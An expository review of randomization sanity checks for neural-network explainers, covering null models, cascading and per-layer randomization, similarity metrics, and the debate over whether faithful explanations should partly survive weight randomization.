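# Choosing null models and similarity metrics for randomization tests of explainers

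## What a randomization test of an explainer compares

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. What the network has learned is stored in the weights, in a form that nobody can read directly. Researchers have built many explainers, which are procedures that take a trained network and return something readable, such as a heat map of the pixels that mattered for a classification, or a sentence about what the network was representing at one word of a text. A randomization test checks whether an explainer's results depend on what the network has learned. The tester applies the explainer to the trained network and to a comparison network without the learned structure, then measures how far the two results differ.

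Looking at the explanations is a poor substitute for this check. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, points out that a person who sees a heat map highlight an unexpected region cannot tell whether the explainer or the network went wrong. A heat map that highlights the expected region is also weak evidence, since a broken explainer may produce it for a network that relies on something else.

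### The parts of the test

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gave the test its usual form in experiments on image classifiers. The test uses a trained network f, called the studied model, and an explainer E, which returns the explanation E(f, x) for f on the input x. It also uses a null model, f̃, which lacks the learned structure the explanation should reflect. In the simplest case, f̃ has the same architecture as f, and the tester redraws all its weights from a random distribution. The tester computes E(f, x) and E(f̃, x) on the same inputs, measures how much the explanations in each pair differ, for instance by correlating two heat maps, and applies a rule to the resulting numbers to decide whether the explainer passes or fails.

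A model with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows why the explanation should change when the weights are randomized. If the explainer returns the gradient, meaning the rate at which the output changes with each input, it returns (w₁, w₂) at every x. With weights (3, −0.5), raising x₁ by one raises the output by 3 and raising x₂ by one lowers it by 0.5, so x₁ is the more important input. If the new random weights are (−0.2, 1.1), the gradient becomes (−0.2, 1.1) and x₂ is the more important input. An explainer that still returned (3, −0.5) would be describing the old model.

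An edge detector is the opposite case. This classical image-processing routine marks where brightness changes sharply, and its only input is the image, so its outputs for f and f̃ are identical under any null model. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless found edge-detector images strikingly similar to the maps that some widely used explainers produced for Inception v3, an image classifier. The edges also coincided with parts of the image that looked relevant to the predicted class. Adebayo and colleagues call a change of model or data that leaves an explanation the same an invariance, and they hold that one can safely reject an explainer for a task if it has an invariance that the task rules out. For example, an explainer that returns the same picture for every model is no use for debugging a model.

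### Kinds of explainer

An attribution map gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a number for its importance. The simplest maps come from formulas with no trained parameters of their own, so the model and the input determine the map. One formula is the gradient. Another multiplies the gradient by the input, entry by entry. A third, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a blank baseline input to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs.

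Selector networks also produce attribution maps, but they learn to do so through training. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) trained a second network, the Explainer, to produce masks for an image classifier with frozen weights. A mask hides everything except the parts of the image that are relevant to the classifier. Once trained, the Explainer produces a separate mask for each class in a single pass.

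Activations are the vectors of numbers that a network computes between its input and output. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few active units out of a large set. In the main experiments of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), the sparse autoencoder had 64 times as many units as the activation vector had entries, and only 32 of them could be active at once. Each unit, or latent, has its own direction in activation space, and researchers hope it stands for one recognizable concept. A sparse autoencoder often has tens of thousands of latents, too many to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one from the texts that activate it most.

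A verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in words, without using a dictionary. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained one on about a million examples with known answers. Each example was a prompt with activation vectors inserted at placeholder positions, followed by a question, such as whether the text that produced the activations had a positive sentiment. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a verbalizer without known answers. One language model turns an activation h into a text, which serves as the explanation, and a second turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ. The trained autoencoders recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

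### Keeping a learned explainer fixed or retraining it

With a gradient map the tester has no decision to make about the explainer. The new weights go into the old formula. Selector networks, sparse autoencoders and verbalizers are learned explainers, with parameters θ that came out of training on the studied model, and the tester has to decide what happens to θ when the null model takes that model's place. One option is to keep θ as it is and feed the explainer the null model's activations. The other is to train a new explainer on the null model, from the beginning. (A further kind of experiment randomizes the explainer and leaves the studied model alone. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with a frozen encoder or decoder did only modestly worse than fully trained ones on several measures. That bears on how much the autoencoder's own training contributes, which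 is a separate matter from its dependence on the model.)

Keeping the explainer fixed is close to how people use verbalizers in practice. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on the activations of one model, then applied it unchanged to fine-tuned variants, which are copies of that model with some additional training. Much of the appeal is the lower cost. An auditor will often receive a fine-tuned copy, and according to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), training a new verbalizer for each copy would cost more than the audit.

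As a randomization test, though, the fixed design has a weakness when the explainer is learned. Training fits θ to activations of the kind the studied model produces. A network with random weights may produce very different vectors, and the explainer's results can change just because those vectors are unfamiliar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a similar problem while building their verbalizer. They began with a plain copy of the target model, which had never been given an activation in place of a word, and its explanations were nonsensical until they fine-tuned it on text summaries. Such nonsense would differ greatly from the explanations of the trained model, so an output comparison would count it as a pass, but the tester would have learned only that the inputs were unlike those the explainer was trained on.

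How bad this is depends on how far the null model's activations lie from the familiar ones. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a natural language autoencoder can be used on lightweight fine-tunes of its original model without retraining, and that reconstruction quality drops noticeably only for the largest model. Redrawing every weight, however, changes a model far more than a light fine-tune does. The fixed design is more informative when the explanation does not change, because unfamiliar activations cannot account for a verbalizer giving the same description for a trained model and a random one.

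If a selector network uses the classifier only during training and sees only the image afterwards, it will return the same mask however the classifier is randomized, unless it is retrained. Without retraining, it would fail every randomization test, so the test is informative for this type of selector only if the tester retrains it with the randomized classifier. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that maps from a related masking method pass the test, based on the similarity between maps for the original classifier and maps for one with successive layers randomized. How to interpret that similarity depends on whether the masking network was trained with the randomized classifier.

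Retraining the explainer on each model removes the problem of unfamiliar activations. Heap and colleagues trained separate sparse autoencoders on the trained and randomized versions of each language model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also uses retraining, in a test that reruns the whole method on every null model. Its experiments train separate probes for each of 100 null models. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as sentiment, from the activations.

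Retraining a learned explainer adds a second source of variation. Training starts from random values and passes through the data in a random order, so two explainers trained on the same model can differ. Some of the distance between an explainer trained on f and one trained on f̃ will therefore come from retraining rather than from the change of model. To estimate how much, the tester can train a second explainer on f, changing only the random seed, and measure its distance from the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of the latents in a dictionary trained on f have no close match in a dictionary trained on f̃, and 35 per cent have none in a second dictionary trained on f. The change of model then accounts for perhaps five of the 40 percentage points. The second explainer matters most when the tester compares outputs, but scores also vary between runs.

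It is unclear what retraining a verbalizer from scratch would involve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both halves of their autoencoder as copies of the target model. A copy of a model with random weights cannot write a sentence, so a tester would have to start from the trained weights, and the retrained explainer would retain the studied model's knowledge of language. The compute required also varies with model size. Karvonen and colleagues report that training an oracle took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90, on a newer type of GPU, for one with 70 billion. Retraining is practical for a handful of null models of the smaller size but less practical for a hundred of the larger.

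### Comparing outputs and comparing scores

The tester also has to choose what to measure. An output comparison measures how similar the two explanations are, and a pass means low similarity. It is seldom clear how low the similarity must be. *SUNY* (2023), which introduces an explainer for image classifiers, bases its pass on visible changes in the maps of one example image. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) reports rank correlations between the maps before and after reinitializing the last layer of a classifier, which range from 0.11 to 0.49 across seven methods. It counts its own method, at 0.18, as passing because three of the others scored much higher. One of those three is the plain gradient, at 0.30, which Adebayo and colleagues had counted among the methods that pass. The two results don't contradict each other, because the set-ups differ.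 But this kind of pass depends on how a method ranks against others, so comparing it with different methods could have changed the result.

Sometimes a randomization test should compare explanations over many inputs instead of a single pair of outputs. *audioLIME*, an explainer for music classifiers, gives a weight to each component of a recording, such as the piano. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) observes that audioLIME will return weights for any classifier, trained or not, and that these may or may not look reasonable. The paper's test uses 10 untrained classifiers and checks for a difference in which components are ranked most important over many songs.

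In a score comparison, the tester scores the quality of each explanation, and a clear gap between the scores counts as a pass. Heap and colleagues used, among other measures, the auto-interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict where a latent is active from a written description of that latent. In many of their settings, randomized models scored close to trained ones, which is a fail on this criterion. The studied model's score need not be the higher one. In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024), the score measures how uncertain an explanation is, and it should rise as the tester randomizes more layers. The *Dead Salmons* paper replaces judgement by eye with a p-value, based on how many null models score at least as well as the studied one.

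The two kinds of comparison can give different results for the same explainer. In the experiments of Heap and colleagues, latents from randomized models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model reads), while latents from the trained model became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The dictionaries therefore differed in content, but their descriptions got similar scores. An explainer could pass an output comparison and fail a score comparison in such a case. A score comparison also needs a score that means the same thing for both models, and some scores do not. For example, one standard measure for sparse autoencoders is how much of a language model's predictive performance survives when rebuilt activations replace the real ones. As Heap and colleagues note, this makes sense only for the trained model, because a randomized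 one predicts very badly with or without the replacement.

### Necessary and not sufficient

An explainer must pass the test if its explanations are to support claims about what a model has learned, because one that returns the same result after the learned weights are randomized does not depend on them. Adebayo and colleagues allow that an explainer that ignores the weights might still convey something about the architecture, which is enough for some tasks. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that randomizing only the upper layers leaves part of the network's activity nearly unchanged, so a faithful explanation should keep some resemblance to the original. To be trusted, an explanation therefore has to depend on the learned weights, but its similarity to the original doesn't have to fall as low as possible after randomization.

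An explainer can pass the test and still be wrong. Suppose an explainer for the two-weight model returns the gradient in the wrong order, (w₂, w₁). New weights give a new explanation, so it passes as well as the correct gradient does, but it ranks the wrong input as more important whenever the two weights differ in size. An explainer that adds random noise to its maps may score even better, because noise lowers the similarity between any two maps. The *Shortcomings* paper makes this objection to the test.

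Verbalizers can more easily pass the test for bad reasons, because they have knowledge of their own. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that the descriptions often reflected the verbalizer's knowledge rather than the studied model's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their explanations can contain false details about the model's input text, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The verbalizer might well not name that king if it were given a null model's activations, but the claim about him would still be false.

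## The case that explanations must change when learned weights are destroyed

Failing a randomization test counts against an explainer for every task that depends on what the network has learned, though passing one may prove little. Adebayo and colleagues give debugging, finding outliers in the data, and working out which relationship between inputs and labels the network learned as examples of such tasks. The faults that an engineer might hope to diagnose with an explainer include a programming mistake that resets some of a classifier's weights to random values just before use (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*). If the explainer returns the same heat map for the damaged network as for the intact one, the engineer cannot find the fault from the map.

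The main attraction of this argument is that a tester can use it without knowing what a correct explanation looks like. Nobody can say in advance which pixels should be bright in a heat map for a network with millions of weights. The tester needs only two networks that differ in a way that matters for the task, and a network that classifies well differs from one that has learned nothing about as much as a tester could want.

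Strictly, the argument covers only explainers that give identical results for the two networks. In experiments the maps are usually very similar but not identical, and the small difference might in principle reveal the fault. Concluding that very similar maps are useless for debugging therefore requires assuming that the person reading them will miss the difference. That seems a safe assumption for heat maps judged by eye, though it concerns readers as well as explainers.

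### Three ways of destroying the weights

In full reinitialization, the tester redraws every weight at once and compares the explanations before and after. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray. Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient map, gave virtually indistinguishable results for the trained network and for a copy with random weights. Such a match suggests that the explanation depends on none of the learned weights. If the maps differ, the tester knows only that some learned weight in the network affects the map.

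Cascading randomization gives a more detailed result:

1. The tester computes the explanation for the trained network.
2. The tester redraws the weights of the output layer, leaves every other layer as trained, and computes the explanation again.
3. The tester redraws the next layer down as well, and continues in this way until no trained weights remain.

Measuring similarity to the original explanation after each step gives a curve. After step 2, the activations below the output layer are the same as in the trained network, but the class scores computed from them are meaningless. If the curve falls steeply here, the explainer depends on how the network turns its features into a decision. If it stays high until the last few steps, the explainer depends mostly on the layers near the input. Because the damage accumulates, the cascade cannot isolate the contribution of a single layer. Once the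 map is noise, the tester cannot see the effect of randomizing the layers further down.

The remaining procedure randomizes one layer at a time. The tester redraws a layer's weights, computes the explanation, and restores the trained weights before moving on to another layer. This shows which layers the explanation depends on while the rest of the network is intact.

A small example shows why the procedures can disagree. Suppose a network computes hidden values Wx from the input x, and then a class score v·(Wx). An explainer rates each input by the size of its weights in W, without using v. Full reinitialization changes W, so the explainer passes. The first step of the cascade changes only v, and the map does not change, which reveals that the explainer does not use v. Randomizing one layer at a time confirms that the map depends only on W. Such an explainer would not help explain why the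 network prefers one class to another, because that also depends on v.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs. The trained network's top five predictions include the correct label for 93.9 per cent of test images. They randomized it in 17 blocks, redrawing the filter weights, the biases and the variables of batch normalization, a step that rescales activations between layers. Leaving the batch-normalization variables unchanged would have kept some learned values in the supposedly random network. They also used small networks trained on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. On MNIST, their convolutional network was 99.2 per cent accurate and their fully connected network was 98.7 per cent accurate.

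The new weights came from a truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve without its extreme tails. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues asked how much the result depended on how the weights were reinitialized. Uniformly distributed weights gave the same results, which partly answers the question. But this comparison changes only the shape of the distribution, and every null model in these tests still discards the trained values altogether.

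### Which explainers changed

The plain gradient and GradCAM both passed. GradCAM starts from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each of which records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and keeps the positive part. In the cascade, both explainers gave drastically different maps as soon as the output layer was randomized, and the maps did not recover as more layers were randomized. This makes sense for GradCAM, because random output weights change the gradients, so GradCAM combines the same feature maps in different proportions.

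Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps changed little as the cascade went on. Most of the networks in these experiments use the ReLU function, which replaces negative activations with zero. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the network as usual, but at each ReLU it also replaces negative gradient values with zero, which gives much cleaner pictures. Guided GradCAM multiplies such a picture by the GradCAM map, entry by entry.

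Adebayo and colleagues first wrote that Guided Backpropagation was completely invariant to randomization, but later withdrew the word "completely" in an erratum on their code page. The method is invariant to the weights of the higher layers, but randomizing the lower layers distorts its maps. Even with every weight random, the map still looks much like the input image. Guided Backpropagation therefore resembles the explainer in the small example, which depended on W and not on v, and the correction barely weakens the case against using it to explain decisions. The reviewer who asked about reinitialization also noticed that the Guided GradCAM maps in the submitted paper looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps. That should not happen, since GradCAM gives some regions a weight of zero. The failure of Guided GradCAM is therefore not clearly independent of the failure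 of Guided Backpropagation as evidence.

Gradients were also not judged favourably at first. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a short forerunner of the main paper, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that the rank correlation for gradients fell initially and then stayed remarkably consistent as the middle blocks of Inception v3 were randomized. They concluded that random and trained networks produced similar explanations in general. The main paper replaced this general claim with a separate verdict for each method. It used several similarity measures, which do not always agree, and added a test with networks trained on permuted labels.

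Later studies found the same kind of failure in more methods. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran the cascade on explainers that, like Guided Backpropagation, send something other than the true gradient back through the network. These included layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Of the methods of this family that they tested, in their commonly used variants, only DeepLIFT depended properly on the later layers. In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues repeated the cascade on VGG-16, another image classifier, and also found that several of these methods were invariant to the weights of the higher layers. Researchers still use the cascade on new architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of an image classifier designed to be interpretable, and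 treats the large variation in the maps after randomization as evidence that they show what the model uses.

### Why a random network can produce a recognizable picture

It is odd at first sight that a network with random weights should give anything other than noise. Adebayo and colleagues examined the simplest case in which it does. Their network slides a single 3×3 filter w across a grey-scale image x, applies a ReLU σ to each response, and adds up the results:

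l(x) = Σᵢⱼ σ((w∗x)ᵢⱼ)

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 where the filter's response is zero or more and 0 where it is negative. Away from the border of the image, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running over −1, 0 and 1.

The filter is the same everywhere, so the gradient at a pixel depends only on the pattern of ones and zeros around it. In an evenly lit region that pattern is the same at every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, some nearby responses change sign, which changes the pattern and therefore the gradient.

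Suppose a row of eight pixels has brightness 1 in the first four and 5 in the last four, and a random filter multiplies the left neighbour by 0.5, the pixel itself by −0.9 and the right neighbour by 0.2. The response is negative everywhere except at the fourth pixel, where it is 0.5 − 0.9 + 1.0 = 0.6. The gradient is therefore 0.5, −0.9 and 0.2 at pixels three, four and five, and zero elsewhere. Reversing the filter's signs changes the gradient to 0.7, −0.7 and 0.4 at those pixels and 0.2 elsewhere, except at the ends of the row. Both maps mark where the brightness jumps, although neither filter has learned anything. All three values at the edge differ between the maps, so a numerical comparison can detect a change that a person looking at them might not notice.

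The reviewers of Adebayo and colleagues' paper were not fully convinced by this analysis. One called it hand-wavy and pointed out that the maps do not strictly imitate an edge detector. Another objected that a one-layer convolutional network really is a combination of edge detection and pooling, so edges in its explanation need not be a fault of the explainer. That seems right for the one-layer network. The calculation explains why edges are weak evidence that an explanation reflects training, but it does not show that every explanation with edges is wrong.

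Explainers that multiply the gradient by the input preserve the image more simply, because the image is a factor in the product. Adebayo and colleagues held an image fixed, replaced the gradient with random vectors, and found that the image's structure dominated the product, especially when most of the image was zero. In an MNIST digit, the black background stays at zero whatever the gradient is, so the digit's shape remains visible. Integrated gradients with a black baseline has the same property. A reviewer thought the main problem was treating black as special, which makes some sense for pen strokes but much less for photographs.

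*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class the tester asks about, in a network with one layer of N random filters, a ReLU and a random output layer. Each image patch y contributes to the map a sum of the filters that respond to it (those with w·y > 0), each multiplied by a coefficient from the output layer. These filters point towards y on average, and their components in other directions cancel out. The plain gradient uses coefficients of both signs, so the components along y also cancel, leaving noise. Guided Backpropagation sets the negative coefficients to zero, so the sum is roughly a multiple of y, and the patches together approximate the image. For filters of size 3×3×3, about a thousand are enough to bring the error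 below 0.1. The theorem assumes random weights, but Nie and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation maps from a trained VGG-16 barely changed from class to class.

Sixt and colleagues trace the failure of several related methods to the repeated multiplication of non-negative matrices. In some versions of relevance propagation, each layer passes relevance back through a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose each layer has two units, and every layer sends 70 per cent of the first unit's relevance to the first unit below and 30 per cent to the second, while the second unit's relevance splits 40 to 60. If all the relevance starts on the first output unit, the split after three layers is about 58 to 42. If it starts on the second, the split is about 56 to 44. The starting point barely affects the result, and in a deep network the output layer can do little more than rescale the map.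 Negative contributions can prevent this. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, it also lost its dependence on the later layers.

A network's architecture may also shape its explanations. In an earlier paper, Adebayo and colleagues split a network into lower layers g and upper layers u, so that the output is u(g(x)), and conjectured that the explanations they tested mostly reflected g. They also noted that g captures a good deal about images before any training. They cite a classifier that reached 2 per cent error on MNIST when trained on the features of a random convolutional network. A random network is thus a null model for what training added, not for everything the network can do.

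### Limits that the authors set

Adebayo and colleagues offer the tests as sanity checks for people designing new explainers, and describe their paper as a step towards more rigorous evaluation rather than a verdict on existing methods. An explainer can pass the tests by depending strongly on the learned weights and still be of little help in finding a mislabelled example, as a 2020 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues shows. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs with 10 per cent of the training labels wrong. For individual training images, they compared this network's maps with maps from a network trained with the right label. The structural similarity, an index of how alike two images look, was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, including the gradient.

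The same experiments include an apparent counterexample, but it does little to show that Guided Backpropagation depends on what the network learned. The researchers placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, and the network learned to rely on the background. All 15 methods scored well at highlighting it, with Guided Backpropagation at 0.82 and the gradient at 0.83. But the score compares each map with a reference built from the same method's map of the background alone, so an edge detector would probably have scored well too. On a fixed reference that marks the whole background, the two methods scored 0.58 and 0.62.

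Yona and Greenfeld (2021) question how well the original experiments support their conclusions, arguing that the tasks Adebayo and colleagues used to evaluate the explainers introduce a form of confounding. For example, if the pixels that matter for a task lie along the outlines of objects, a correct map for the trained network may resemble an edge-like map for the random one, partly because of the task.

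People may not use the information in an explanation that passes the test. In the 2020 paper, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw each classifier's predictions and maps made by the gradient or one of two related methods. They firmly rejected a classifier with a randomized top layer, but because its labels were wrong and rarely because of the maps. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be specific to tasks where people can judge the labels for themselves.

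## The case that a faithful explanation should partly survive randomization

After the first steps of a cascade, the lower layers still respond to the image exactly as before. Binder, Weber and colleagues argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a faithful explanation has to reflect this, so it should partly resemble the original explanation. They accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they object to treating a larger change as a better result.

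### Two tests that disagree

The paper starts from a disagreement between the randomization test and occlusion tests, which alter the image and leave the model unchanged. The tester hides the regions that a map rates as most important and records the drop in the class score. A faster drop counts in favour of the map. Binder and colleagues ran such a test on three image classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) with 1000 ImageNet photographs. In each photograph, they replaced the 30 squares with the highest average importance, each 8 or 15 pixels wide, with the same squares from a blurred copy.

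Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test. But Guided Backpropagation and relevance propagation did worse than the gradient methods on the cascade. Both tests are supposed to measure how well a map reflects the model, so at least one of them must be measuring something else.

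Occlusion tests also rest on assumptions. Hiding part of a photograph produces an image unlike those the network was trained on, and the result depends on what the tester puts in the gap. Binder and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but point out that the test at least examines the trained model, whereas nobody would use a partly randomized network. Their choice of blurring may also favour some methods. Blurring removes edges but barely changes an even patch of sky, so a map that marks edges will pick out squares that blurring changes a lot, whatever the network has learned. Guided Backpropagation produces maps of roughly this kind. An edge detector would have been a useful comparison, but it is not among the methods shown.

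### What the lower layers ignore

The main argument considers a model of the form f(x) = g(φ(x)), where the layers in φ keep their trained weights and the tester randomizes the layers in g. If φ does not depend on some input feature xᵢ, then neither does g(φ(x)), whatever weights g has. A faithful explainer should therefore give xᵢ an importance of zero for the trained model and for every randomized version of it.

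Many explainers do this by construction. For the gradient, the chain rule gives

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂g/∂φₖ)(∂φₖ/∂xᵢ),

and randomizing g changes only the first factor of each term. If all the second factors are zero, the sum is zero as well. Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input features, have the same property as an axiom.

These shared zeros can keep a similarity score high. As an invented example, suppose that φ ignores 80 of an image's 100 pixels, and that randomizing g gives the other 20 new importance values unrelated to the old ones. If the 20 values are all positive, the rank correlation between the maps is still about 0.98, because both maps rank the same 20 pixels above the other 80. If the values have random signs and the tester keeps the signs, the expected correlation is zero, because the ignored pixels sit in the middle of both rankings. Binder and colleagues also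 note that the maps resemble each other most when absolute values are used.

The strict argument probably covers few pixels in a real photograph, because the lower layers of a classifier are likely to respond at least slightly to almost everything. A weak response is a looser constraint than no response, because g can amplify it. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the pattern carries over. Binder and colleagues took a trained VGG-16, kept everything up to layer 12, and randomized the remaining layers with five different seeds. They compared relevance-propagation maps for three photographs, labelled "tench", "golf ball" and "church".

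Much of the structure remained after randomization. The outline of the fish, the contours of the fingers, the flagstick, the ball and the hole stood out before and after, while the lake, the skin and the grass stayed unimportant. To find the source of this structure, the researchers also applied relevance propagation to the summed activations at layer 12, without any classifier on top, and the lake and the grass already had low importance there. The result fits the argument, but it rests on a visual comparison of three images.

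### Large activations and skip connections

Random upper layers also tend to preserve the influence of whatever was most active below them. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose that nₗ of the inputs are large and nₛ are small, with every large input at least K times every small one. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. When the large inputs make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones together contribute at least as much is no more than

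½ − (1/π) arctan(K / √(nₛ/nₗ)).

With K = 10 and equal numbers of large and small inputs, this probability is about 3 per cent. It rises to about 9 per cent if the small inputs are nine times as numerous as the large ones, and would be 25 per cent if all the inputs were the same size. Binder and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of their three trained classifiers and found them low, especially in layers where at least half of the activations are close to zero. So the channels that are most active at the top of φ will usually dominate the output of a random g, and the image regions that activate them will remain prominent in the map.

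The theorem concerns a single neuron, and only the observed maps support extending it to a whole network. Applying it to explanations also requires assuming that the explainer gives the larger of two positive contributions at least as much importance as the smaller. Gradient times input, Shapley values and one form of relevance propagation satisfy this assumption. The plain gradient is not listed among them, and for one neuron it returns the weight regardless of the size of the activation. A gradient map may therefore change more than maps from the other methods without being any less faithful to what it measures.

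Many networks also have skip connections, which copy the input of a group of layers and add it to the group's output. Randomizing those layers leaves the copy intact. Locally, the model behaves roughly like a sum A(x; θ) + B(x), in which only A depends on the random weights θ. If an explainer explains a sum by adding the explanations of its parts, randomizing θ cannot change B's contribution to the explanation.

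Binder and colleagues tested this on ResNet-34 by randomizing one convolutional layer at a time, at four depths, and comparing the 1000 class scores, or logits, before and after. The logits remained correlated with their original values. When the random layer was in the last block of the network, the relevance-propagation map for the correct class hardly changed. The part of the map that passed through the skip connection was practically the same as before, and it was stronger than the part that passed through the random weights, which changed a great deal.

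This is good evidence about randomizing one layer at a time, but a cascade is different because the output layer is random from the first step. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 fell to about 0.001, which is chance for 1000 classes, as soon as they randomized one layer, whether they started from the output or the input. The unchanged logits in the ResNet-34 experiment therefore cannot justify similar maps in a cascade.

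The network's tendency to respond to some regions of the image and not others survives the early steps of a cascade. How much of a map should survive depends on what the map is for. If it is meant to show which regions affect the output at all, much of it should remain. If it is meant to show why the network chose "tench" over the other classes, most of the detail should change, because a random g contains no information about the classes. Such a map should still leave out the regions that φ doesn't respond to.

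The explainer itself may also cause the similarity. The VGG-16 and ResNet-34 maps all come from relevance propagation, and Sixt and colleagues had found that common versions of that method do not depend on the later layers' weights. Both accounts predict that the maps will look alike after randomization, so the experiments do little to show which is correct. DeepLIFT does depend on the later layers, which suggests that trained lower layers do not force an explainer to be insensitive to the rest. Binder and colleagues also do not say how much similarity a faithful explainer should retain. Their argument shows that some similarity is legitimate, but it can't establish whether this holds for the similarity of Guided Backpropagation's maps.

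### Changing which layers the tester randomizes

One remedy is to randomize the layers from the input upwards. This destroys the strongly activated features first, so the random layers no longer receive them. Dembinsky and colleagues list both orders among the usual forms of the test, but few studies have compared them. Hedström and colleagues did so on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Every method scored better when randomization started from the input, and the gaps between methods narrowed. Guided Backpropagation and a version of relevance propagation now changed more, though they had seemed almost unaffected by randomization from the output downwards. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

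They also looked at explanations of intermediate layers. Randomizing the first layer changed the explanations of both an intermediate layer and the output, while randomizing the last layer changed only the output's explanations, and by less. They interpret this as evidence that starting randomization from the input disrupts the model more thoroughly, though they say the procedure still needs validation.

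This order can hide the fault that the original cascade is best at finding. An explainer that uses the lower weights and ignores the upper ones will change at the first step and appear to pass. This may partly explain the improved scores of Guided Backpropagation. A method that depends mainly on the lower layers should score better in this order, whether or not Binder and colleagues are right about the original one.

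The order in which layers are randomized may matter less for explainers that use only a model's inputs and outputs, since randomizing either end of the network disrupts the output. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) ran the test in both directions on an explainer for embeddings, the vectors that a network assigns to its inputs. Both times, the structure in the maps disappeared after just one layer was randomized.

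The other remedy is to skip the intermediate steps and test only after randomizing the whole network. This leaves no trained φ whose features could carry over into the explanation. Hedström and colleagues build one of their repaired versions of the test on this comparison, and *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses it to score explainers for satellite and aerial images. Like randomization that starts from the input, this comparison cannot reveal that an explainer ignores the upper layers.

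Full randomization can also leave nothing to explain. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applied the test to LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimate importance by hiding segments of an image and observing the output. The output of a fully randomized ResNet-50 no longer depended on the segments, so both methods returned a constant map. The paper assigns constant maps a similarity of 0 by convention, which counts as a complete change, even though a constant map was the correct answer for that network. The result is also little evidence of how the explainers would behave on a less degenerate network.

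Binder and colleagues suggest two refinements for testers who want to keep the original order. The tester could measure change only at input features to which φ responds, or could remove the contribution of the skip connections before comparing maps. Either refinement would have to be adapted to each architecture, so the test would lose its generality. The first also requires an explainer that the tester already trusts, because the tester has to attribute φ's activations to the input to find the features to which φ responds.

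### A verdict or a ranking

Binder and colleagues conclude that a similarity score can support a judgement about whether randomization affects an explanation, but they oppose using it to rank explainers. In the 2022 preprint, they say that the score should not be used to distinguish between two methods that both pass. In the version published in 2023, they say that it should not be used to distinguish between methods at all. A faithful map inherits some similarity, and they also prove that uninformative noise can achieve very low structural similarity, so the lowest score need not belong to the best method.

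The case against ranking is convincing, but the yes-or-no test is weaker than it sounds. Hedström and colleagues observe that the explanations from every method they evaluated changed to some degree, so if any change is enough, all of those methods pass. The test then catches only explainers that do not use the weights, such as an edge detector. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) requires a substantial change instead. That would be more useful, but it needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how much the randomized model differs from the original in the respects that the explanation is about. Without a measure of that difference, an intermediate score supports neither a pass nor a fail.

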